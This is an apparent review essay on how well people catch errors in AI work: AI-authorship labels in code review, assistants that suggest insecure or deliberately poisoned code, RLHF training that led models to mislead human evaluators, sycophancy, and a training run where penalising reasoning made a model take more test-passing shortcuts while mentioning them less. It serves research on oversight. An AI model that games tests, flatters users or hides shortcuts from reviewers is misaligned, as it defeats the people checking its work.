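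Programmers who knew that Copilot wrote the code may also have known what to look for. In interviews, some participants said that people tend to get details wrong, while Copilot gets the details right and the logic wrong. Two of Copilot's mistakes were ones that few people would make. In the path-finding program, it wrote the answers to the sample tests directly into the code, and several participants wondered whether the numbers had some special meaning. In the zoo program, it treated a lion as having feathers. A programmer who thinks a person wrote the code may spend time looking for the reason behind such a line, while one who knows that Copilot wrote it can delete it.

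Another explanation is that the informed group used Copilot more. Both groups could ask it for help, and more help could have led to better repairs even if the informed programmers spotted no more bugs. Tang and colleagues counted repairs, so a programmer who found a bug but couldn't fix it got no credit. They also did not report how often people changed code that had been correct.

With only 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers could account for much of the difference. Twenty of the 28 participants had never used Copilot. The tool is also old, as sample records in the paper date from autumn 2022. Coding assistants have improved a great deal since then, so someone who now expects an AI to make absurd errors may look for the wrong kinds of mistakes.

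### Code with an AI label

Tang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the label would have helped with bugs that people made. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used only code that people wrote before ChatGPT and Copilot were available. The researchers planted faults in it and asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. Some sections had a label with the name of an invented AI tool, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers varied which files had labels, so some participants saw a section with a label and others saw it without one.

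Reviewers looked at code for longer when it was labeled as AI-written. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on one complicated six-line section, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line section. It made little difference on very short or simple sections.

The label did not change how far reviewers' eyes jumped between points. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of careful reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without being more thorough. The measurements don't establish this, because a reviewer can make jumps of the same length but think for longer at each point, and so find more faults. The researchers did not score whether reviewers found the planted faults, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

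The prompt may also account for some of the extra time. In interviews, 14 of the 32 reviewers said they had used it to check whether the code did what its supposed author had asked or to understand what the code was for. A label without a prompt might have had a smaller effect.

Twelve reviewers said they looked for different things in the labelled code, depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it more expected few logic errors, so they checked readability and whether the code matched the rest of the project. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One developer in this group thought tests would catch most of a person's mistakes but could miss an AI's. The other 20 reviewers said the label had not changed their approach.

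Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, tested a much plainer label on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three came from earlier studies and contained planted bugs, while the fourth was AI-generated and had none. The description of each change said either that its author had used AI to help generate the code or that no AI had been used. The author was also labeled as either a Level 1 Engineer (junior) or a Principal Engineer (senior), and the researchers assigned both labels at random.

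Mentioning AI had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. It lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. The senior title raised competence ratings by 0.18 and also led engineers to rate the same code as better written, more readable and more secure.

Belief about the author's rank affected the engineers' opinion of the code, but neither label detectably changed how many comments they left on it. The number of comments is the experiment's closest measure of error-catching, though a rough one, because an engineer may comment on a variable's name and miss the bug on the next line. Butler and colleagues do not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found.

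Some engineers may not have noticed the sentence about AI. In optional feedback, 28 of 238 responses mentioned AI when the author had supposedly used it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not. This shows that some engineers noticed the sentence, but it can't be used to estimate how many did.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Tang and colleagues counted repairs, Khojah and colleagues recorded eye movements, and Butler and colleagues collected ratings and comments. All three results could hold for the same group of programmers, who might look longer at an AI's code and fix more of its bugs without thinking less of the person who submitted it. Where the measures overlap, the results agree. Tang and colleagues' informed programmers spent 23% more time with their eyes fixed on a point, and Khojah and colleagues' reviewers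 also looked longer at code with an AI label.

The label's usefulness also depends on where the errors came from. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the information was true and Copilot had made the bugs, so expecting an AI's mistakes could help people find them. In the other two code studies, the label had nothing to do with which bugs were present, so it couldn't help reviewers find them. It couldn't help the teachers either, because Goulas and colleagues had chosen grading errors that both people and ChatGPT make. The label's effect on the harsh grades therefore can't be a sensible use of information about the error.

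An AI label can also leave the average number of errors found unchanged if reviewers react to it in opposite ways. In an invented example, a batch of AI-written code contains 70 logic errors and 30 style errors. A reviewer who divides attention evenly finds 40% of each kind, or 40 errors. A reviewer who concentrates on one kind finds 60% of that kind and 20% of the other. A distrustful reviewer who sees the label and concentrates on logic will then find 48 errors, and a trusting one who concentrates on style will find 32. With equal numbers of each reviewer, the average is 40, the same as without the label. Butler and colleagues' result could hide a split like this, since some of Khojah and colleagues' reviewers reported changing their focus in these two ways.

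Butler and colleagues attribute their result mainly to habit. In their study, 97.8% of the engineers used AI to write code at least occasionally, so a colleague's use of it was unremarkable. They cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler and colleagues also point out that, under their label, AI was a tool and a person remained responsible for the code. In an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, engineers rejected more patches when they were labeled as written solely by a machine.

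Habit would also change what people assume about unlabeled work. In Tang and colleagues' study, most programmers who weren't told where the code came from did not suspect an AI, but programmers today might assume that one had helped with almost any code. Telling them that an AI had helped would then add little, and telling them that a person had written every line might affect their review more.

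The AI label seemed to make programmers more careful, but it made teachers more accepting. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Tang and colleagues asked people to repair the code, so both groups of programmers had reason to expect bugs, and they could run the programs to see what went wrong. The teachers had no warning that the grade was wrong. The AI had also supposedly judged someone else's work, and people may find it harder to reject an AI's judgment than something it produced.

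A label saying only that an AI did the work leaves reviewers to remember for themselves that AI can make errors, and many may not. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, all participants knew that an AI was making the recommendations. Of those who had also read that AI can make errors, 93% reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those who had not.

None of these experiments varied both the real author and the stated one. A researcher could do so by taking code written by people and by a current AI, with its original bugs, and labelling half of each set truthfully and half falsely. If an AI label helped reviewers find more bugs only in the AI's code, they would be using what they know about its mistakes, whereas if it helped equally with both, they would just be looking harder.

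## Programmers given insecure code by an assistant

Programmers usually discover that code is broken by running it, but insecure code can pass every ordinary test and still let an attacker in. A website that stores passwords badly works as well as one that stores them properly until someone steals the database. A reviewer who accepts an assistant's code because it runs will therefore miss this kind of error.

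Everyone who had an assistant in the studies below knew that a machine was suggesting the code, but many still accepted insecure code. An "AI-written" label, which may help programmers repair ordinary bugs, would have given them no new information.

### An early assistant and misplaced confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks in three programming languages. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and the other 14 worked without it. Both groups could search the web, and the researchers told everyone that the problems were related to security.

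| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. On the signing task, the assistant often suggested code libraries whose documentation includes a warning that they are insecure. People who copied the suggestion didn't need to open the documentation, so they never saw the warning.

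When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the overall difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), although the paper's summary calls it significant. Later results also vary. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small, secure web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The security of the code did not differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

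Perry and colleagues' more useful finding for reviewers is that, on every task, people with the assistant were more confident on average that their answers were secure than people without it. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, average agreement that they had solved the task securely was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without, so those who worked without it tended to suspect their code was insecure.

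Among people who used the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted it less than those who wrote insecure code. On the file task, the secure group rated their trust at 1.5 and the insecure group at 4.0. On the signing task, the ratings were 1.0 and 3.5. But judging by the percentages in the table, only four people with the assistant solved the file task securely and only one did so on the signing task, so these comparisons rely on very few secure answers.

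Even a reliable link between distrust and safer code wouldn't show that distrust makes people write safer code. Participants rated their trust after finishing, so those who knew enough to recognise an unsafe suggestion could have rejected it and trusted the assistant less as a result. In the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's suggestions, while those without it copied 25%. But in the signing task, experience made almost no difference to copying.

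### Assistants with poisoned training data

Codex could have learned to write insecure code by accident, from ordinary public code. In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately puts harmful examples into a model's training data so that it will suggest insecure code in certain situations. The model works normally otherwise, so its users can have long and accurate experience of a reliable tool and still have no hint of the fault. A belief about how the model was trained could therefore give them information that is missing from its past performance.

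*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) began with a survey of 238 people, about nine in ten of them students. Almost all had used AI coding tools. The researchers later emailed them to ask whether they knew about poisoning attacks, and 91.9% of those who answered did not. The paper doesn't report how many answered.

Of 151 respondents who explained why they trusted code completion tools, which suggest the next piece of a line, 20 mistakenly thought that the suggestions came from verified official documentation. Such tools generally learn from public projects that nobody has checked. One respondent worried that models learn from forum answers that no expert has reviewed. Only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrusting the tools.

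The researchers then brought in 30 professional developers from three companies. Ten used a poisoned tool that, like ChatGPT, wrote code from a description; ten used a poisoned completion tool; and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not reveal the poisoning or their interest in security.

The three tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find a website's internet address. For the encryption task, the tools suggested two insecure choices: a fixed key written into the code and a weak mode of encryption. For the other two, they suggested code that would let an attacker insert their own commands. The table shows how many developers in each group accepted each insecure suggestion, and how many submitted code with that weakness for any reason.

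| Weakness | Accepted from writing tool | Accepted from completion tool | Any cause, writing tool | Any cause, completion tool | Any cause, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database commands | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System commands | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

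Developers with the writing tool accepted 33 of 40 possible insecure suggestions. Most of them skimmed the code, checked that it did what the task required and submitted it.

The completion group accepted only 13 of 40, but this is poor evidence that they were better reviewers. Most of them first searched the web for code, and when they pasted in a complete example, the tool made no suggestion for them to review. One developer in this group had already chosen a secure encryption mode, but he accepted the tool's weak mode without question while fixing an unrelated error.

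In the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote a vulnerable query, so the poisoned tools did no measurable extra harm. Programmers who would make a mistake on their own are unlikely to notice it in someone else's code.

### Why security experts accepted the flaws

Twelve of the 30 developers worked mainly in cybersecurity, four in each group. Counting the individual results gives the following acceptance rates.

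| | Security experts | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tool | 11 of 16 (69%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Completion tool | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Experts did better with one tool and worse with the other. Four people per tool is too small a sample to show much, but Oh and colleagues reasonably conclude that security experts are not necessarily better at handling poisoned suggestions.

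Interviews showed that most experts knew the general dangers, and some had sensed that the study was about security. But most didn't know the secure practices for cryptography, and they said they had focused on getting the programs to work in the time available. The non-experts who used the completion tool often did well because the examples they found online happened to be safe.

One expert with the writing tool distrusted it, but his program still had two of the four weaknesses. He refused the tool's code in two of the three tasks because he wasn't sure it would work, which kept out three of the four insecure suggestions. But he then wrote a fixed key into the encryption code himself, and he accepted the vulnerable query in the database task.

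Another expert knew what to look for and added protection against malicious commands in both the database and address tasks. In the encryption task, he tried to generate a random key, ran into errors, and accepted the tool's fixed key because he was short on time. So even a developer who knows that something is wrong with the code may accept it if the safe version takes too long.

Oh and colleagues suggest that developers will review code more carefully if they understand vulnerabilities and know that assistants sometimes introduce them. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't vary what developers knew about the tool. They could have done this by telling half of the developers about the poisoning. They would also have needed to include some safe suggestions for the same tasks, to measure false alarms.

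### Warning developers about a bad suggestion

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) varied what developers were told. The researchers asked 76 freelancers to store users' passwords, in four conditions. In three of these, the developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5, an insecure method.

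A secure website runs each password through a hash function and stores only the resulting string, which nobody can directly convert back into the password. MD5 is a hash function, but it is so fast that a thief with the stored strings can try enormous numbers of likely passwords until one matches. Functions made for passwords, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow. They also add random data, called a salt, to each password so that two people with the same password get different strings.

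The researchers tried three remedies: prompts to think about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on password storage from OWASP, a software security organisation, and NIST, the US standards agency. All three made developers more aware of security. Yet 32% of those warned about the suggestion still accepted a weak method because they mistakenly thought it was secure, often with confidence.

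Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a warning directly, because the researchers planted the error and recorded who accepted it. The warning was about the suggestion itself rather than the model's training, which made it much more specific than a statement that training data may contain bad code. If about a third of people accept a weak method after such a specific warning, a vaguer one about training seems unlikely to work better.

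The 32% doesn't by itself measure how much the warning helped, because that depends on how many would have accepted MD5 without it. Greater awareness also doesn't necessarily lead to safer code. A developer who takes security more seriously can recheck the suggestion, see that it hashes the password, and still conclude that the code is secure.

### Asking for security

*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested a different kind of instruction. The researchers asked 80 freelancers to build a registration page that stored passwords. A quarter were told to use an AI tool of their choice, a quarter to store the passwords securely, and a quarter to do both, while the rest got no further instruction. The AI tools were ordinary ones. The researchers scored each submission from 0 to 7, where 6 met the industry standard.

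| Instruction | Average score, first submission | Reached 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 0 of 20 |
| Store securely | 4.0 | 10 of 20 |
| Use AI and store securely | 3.3 | 9 of 20 |

A single sentence about security greatly reduced insecure password storage, whether or not the developers also had to use AI. Without it, 32 of the 40 freelancers at first stored passwords in a form that anyone with the database could read, compared with nine when it was included.

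The researchers also found that, among people given both instructions, those who used AI wrote much safer code than those who didn't. The researchers attribute the difference to the assistants, but this explanation is less certain, because the people who didn't use AI had ignored one of their two instructions and may have paid less attention to the other.

A general request for security could work here because a developer who had never heard of bcrypt could ask ChatGPT for a secure method and often get one. With the manipulated assistant in Naiakshina and colleagues' experiment, the obvious place to ask for help was also the source of the bad advice. A request for security is therefore least dependable when the model's training is at fault, unless the developer also consults an independent source.

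The researchers sent a further message to the 41 freelancers who had submitted readable passwords, asking for secure storage. Six declined to change anything. All six had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and they generally believed that the passwords were already encrypted or otherwise safe.

### Knowing what safe code looks like

Suspicion of AI code is already common. In the survey reported in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025), only about a quarter of developers expressed confidence in it. Yardim and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 21 students, 14 of whom said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security. Their reasons included the sensible belief that models are trained on outdated data. But only two of the 21 checked every piece of code before using it.

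Even if a warning persuaded everyone to check, they would still have to recognise the flaw, and a quiz in Oh and colleagues' survey suggests that this is hard. The researchers showed the 238 respondents two pieces of code, each with a security weakness, and asked which lines were vulnerable. The respondents therefore knew that something was wrong, which a warning about training could not tell them for certain. Even so, 41% found the weakness in how the first piece handled its key, 18% found the one in the second piece's encryption, and only 8% found both.

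An invented example based on the second figure shows how the two kinds of help differ. Suppose 100 programmers each receive code with that encryption flaw. Half of them inspect it for security, and 18% of those who inspect it recognise the problem, so nine catch it. A general warning that makes all 100 inspect the code raises the number to 18. A specific rule that lets everyone who inspects the code recognise the flaw raises it to 50, even if no more people inspect it. With both, all 100 would catch it.

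Real rules won't work that perfectly, but they do turn a hard judgement into a simple comparison. A programmer told "Never use this encryption mode" can search for the mode by name, while one told "This model may have learned from insecure code" still has to work out what is wrong with a line that looks normal. The general warning mainly lowers the criterion or increases effort, whereas the rule can raise sensitivity to the flaw it names.

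In Oh and colleagues' experiment, six of the developers without AI tools chose EAX, a secure encryption mode that the official documentation recommends. Several had copied the same web page. Having a correct example to follow was close to having a rule, because they didn't need to know why other modes are weak or have any belief about a model.

The highest-scoring student in Yardim and colleagues' laboratory study read OWASP's advice, which recommends a password-hashing method called Argon2id, and then asked Microsoft's Copilot for code that used Argon2id. The program scored the full 7 points. This student already knew about hashing and salts, but following the same order would help others too, because the requirements came from an independent source and the assistant only had to write the code.

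Developers can also give such rules to the assistant. A guide from OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, recommends instructions that are concise, specific and actionable. Its examples include keeping users' input separate from database commands, and turning off the setting that lets input reach the operating system's command line. Those two rules address the weaknesses in Oh and colleagues' second and third tasks. A poisoned model might not follow them, but a reviewer could check its code against the same rules.

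A rule about one encryption mode doesn't help programmers catch a flaw that nobody has listed, and someone who poisons a model can choose a flaw for that reason. A safe method must also be practical. In the student study, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to two people, but they didn't want to add the library it needed or couldn't get it to work. They asked for an alternative that needed no library and accepted a weaker one.

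## Evaluators judging models whose training made errors harder to see

A programmer who knows that an encryption mode is unsafe can check any model's code for it. Few errors can be caught with a rule like that, and some kinds of training make errors harder to see. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, the model may stop making the mistakes people notice and keep making the others. A reviewer who knew what the training rewarded might be able to work out where to look for the remaining mistakes.

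### Judging answers before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from small language models before and after RLHF (training on human ratings). The models are old now, but few experiments have measured so directly how training affects the errors people miss.

Developers want correct answers, but paying experts to take unlimited time to check every answer would be too expensive. Instead, they collect ratings from people in a hurry, and even those take too long to gather for every output. So they usually train a second program, called a reward model, to imitate the ratings, and then train the language model to get high scores from it.

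In the reading task, the language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and writing an argument for it. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

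In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests (34 on average). Evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They earned more for correct judgements. The researchers had dropped candidates who were careless or blindly agreed with the model.

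| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' mistakes, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, but evaluators approved more of them. The rate of missed errors rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading tasks with the specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming tasks. With the specific reward, evaluators' judgments were worse than chance.

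The evaluators probably did not just become more lenient on the programming task. Approving an extra wrong program adds a mistake, and approving an extra correct one removes a mistake. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. False alarms would then have stayed about level while the catch rate fell from 70% to 52%, so sensitivity (d′) would have fallen by roughly 0.5.

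The evaluators were still trying to find errors. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. A warning that made them work harder could have helped only a little, because they had almost no time left.

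### How the wrong answers had changed

Before RLHF, the model's wrong arguments were often easy to dismiss. One switched answers partway through, and some cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments stuck to one answer, and their mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented afterward was more convincing. In one case, the RLHF-trained model made up statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing.

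The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their tests. These programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators usually looked for first, such as crashes from reading past the end of a list.

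One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. It would have passed three randomly chosen official tests only about 2% of the time. The evaluator therefore missed the error more because their tests resembled the ones the model had been rewarded for passing than because they wrote too few.

### What the evaluators knew

Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators which model had produced an answer, because they wanted a fair comparison. The experiment therefore shows how training changed the errors, but not whether knowing about the training would have helped evaluators catch them.

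Facts about a model's training are probably most worth telling evaluators when they indicate where to look for errors. An evaluator who knows that the developers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests has a reason to write more difficult ones, which need not take more time. "This model had RLHF" is true of most chatbots and, like a general warning about insecure code, doesn't help an evaluator decide where to look.

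Another of the researchers' experiments supports this emphasis on the reward. When they rewarded the models for correctness, measured by the true answers and all the official tests, the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The optimisation method was the same, so evaluators could not have known from its name which model to worry about.

### The reward model that never saw the story

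In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and concluded that flaws in the set-up may explain much of the result. On the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could not check an answer, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right.

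The language model also received little of the story. The code cut passages off so early that, by the critics' estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the critics reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. The critics think this could have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of that result.

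A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Many raters do lack that time. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard, so readers could not have taken these choices into account.

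The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large, at least on the reading task. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and the evaluators did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers.

The critique also notes that the reward model had never seen the story, a more useful fact than any in the original paper. An evaluator who knew this would realise that the model had not been penalised for inventing quotations, and could look for each quotation in the passage. This would quickly expose invented quotations, but not real ones that the model had picked selectively, which also misled evaluators.

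### Models that agree with the user

Some training leads models to make errors that are hard to see because the user already believes them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of ratings published by the AI company Anthropic, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. A model trained on such ratings can learn to agree with people who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model excessively flattering.

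*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. One reason may be that a sycophantic answer can mislead without containing a false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of evidence, in which the model picks examples that fit the user's guess instead of examples that reflect the truth. In an experiment where people tried to discover a rule about numbers, such examples made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses. Random examples helped because some fitted the true rule but contradicted what people expected.

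To judge what a model's examples show, a user needs to know how the model chose them. In an invented example, a user wants to know which whole numbers from 1 to 100 a rule allows. The user suspects that it allows only even numbers, but it allows all of them. The model gives five examples, all even. If it had picked them at random from the allowed numbers, each would be twice as likely under the user's guess as under the true rule, so the five would favour the guess by 32 to 1. But a model that picks examples to suit the user would give even numbers under either rule, so its examples are no evidence for the guess. A user who knew this would stay unsure and ask whether the rule allows 7.

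Every example in that exchange is correct, so it contains no false alarm or missed error. The user missed an omission, like the missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment.

### Telling people that a model flatters

Some users are already roughly right about why models agree with them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some attributed the agreement to human evaluators who reward answers that validate the evaluators' own views. Others thought companies had chosen to make models agreeable to keep people using the product. Some had stopped using AI for emotional matters, which avoids the errors there but doesn't help anyone recognise them.

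Flattery influences people who get no warning about it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants either read an AI's response to an invented dispute or discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Responses that took the user's side changed how people judged the situation and made them less inclined to repair the relationship.

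*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether warning people about sycophantic AI makes them less susceptible to its influence. The researchers randomly assigned 2,610 people to see no label, a label saying only that they were dealing with an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described its effects on relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The warnings changed what people thought of the AI and reduced their dependence on it, but left them just as susceptible to its influence.

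*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that flags an AI's manipulative tactics, also found that the flags changed people's trust in the AI more than how far they intended to rely on its advice. Average trust in the AI's good intentions was 3.51 among people who saw the flags and 5.02 among those who did not.

Warnings seem to work better against a model that argues with the user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people received a general warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their minds, and in one study some of them also learned the model's specific motives. The warning gave some protection. The sycophancy labels may have done so little because people who distrust a flatterer have to start doubting an opinion they already hold, while those who distrust a persuader can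 keep theirs. However, the experiments also differed in other ways.

No experiment seems to have told evaluators that a model was trained to please people and then counted the errors they caught. The warning labels come closest, but they described the model's behaviour instead of its training, and the outcome measured was influence. Researchers also often prompt models to flatter instead of training them to. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, prompted a model to agree with users even when it had doubts and never to say that they were wrong. Flattery learned from ratings may be less blatant and so harder to spot.

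A small addition to Wen and colleagues' design would supply the missing experiment. Researchers could tell half the evaluators what the reward was before they judged the same answers as the other half, then compare the two groups' missed errors and false alarms. A third group, told only that the model was "trained to please", would show whether knowing the specific reward matters.

### When silence about shortcuts stops being reassuring

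A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an explicit description of a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If a model's reasoning usually mentions its shortcuts, reviewers can be reassured when it mentions none. Training can make the lack of any mention less reassuring, as Google found when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

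Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives measurements from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in shortcut-related words.

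Google's figures don't show how common shortcuts were to begin with. The table assumes that the model took them in 100 of every 1,000 solutions at the start, and that it never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Share of silent solutions with a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

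(Mentioned shortcuts fall by much less than 61% here because the model could still mention a shortcut while using fewer words about it.)

A reader who didn't know about the penalty would see far fewer mentions of shortcuts and might conclude that the model had largely stopped taking them, when it was taking more. The reader would also trust solutions that didn't mention a shortcut as much as before, although these were now four times as likely to contain one.

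Under Lijo's formula, using the times in Lijo's example, a reader who thinks that 1.2% of silent solutions contain a shortcut should spend about two minutes checking each one, while a reader who knows that the figure is 5% should spend about nine. By the end of training, the first reader would miss about 32 of the 46 unmentioned shortcuts, and the second would miss about eight.

A reader who knows about the penalty should not treat silence as evidence of a shortcut. Rejecting every silent solution would discard 874 sound ones to stop 46 bad ones. Even if the model had learned never to mention a shortcut, 12.6% of its silent solutions would contain one, the same share as among all its solutions. The reader would then learn nothing from silence and would have to judge the solution as if it had no written reasoning. An open mention of a shortcut would still be as good a reason to object as it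 was before the penalty.

The 36.4% figure depends on how strong the penalty was and how long it lasted, so readers can apply the direction of the change to another model, but not the figure itself. If they hear that training penalised a model's reasoning, they should spend less time on the reasoning and more on the solution, for example by running code on inputs that the tests don't cover. This matters all the more because *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accept more of a model's answers as correct when they can read its reasoning.

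Only the developer is in a good position to tell evaluators whether a model's training made its errors harder to see. Reasoning that mentions no shortcuts can look the same whether the model took none or learned not to mention them.

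## Judges told that a model is usually right

Few reviewers learn what a developer rewarded a model for. They are more likely to know only that the model is good and has more knowledge of the subject than they do.

Suppose someone who has never studied Lojban, a constructed language, has to choose the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". A model explains that the translations differ in one word, which means "cry" in the first and "scream" in the second, and recommends the first. The judge can look up both words, but could easily miss a shade of meaning that is obvious to a fluent speaker. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to help judges like this one evaluate the work of models that know more than they do.

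Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used this question in one of two studies of people judging a model. The judges knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Their belief was about the model's tested reliability. The researchers knew which of its answers were wrong.

### Questioning the model

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and answered again. They could not consult any other source. The researchers had already put every question to the model, and they gave each person three it had answered correctly and one it had not.

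The researchers told judges in a tutorial that the assistant was right more often than wrong but sometimes made things up. They quizzed people on this and replaced anyone who got more than three of the tutorial's questions wrong, so most of the judges presumably believed it. But the researchers never mentioned the figure of 75%, so a judge could have assumed the assistant was right 60% of the time or 95% of the time.

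The judges were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answers.

The model was wrong on 192 of the paper's 768 questions, and judges answered 72 of those correctly, so they caught 37.5% of its errors. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, which gives a low d′ of roughly 0.6. They made about 223 mistakes in total, while a judge who accepted every answer would have made 192 but caught no errors.

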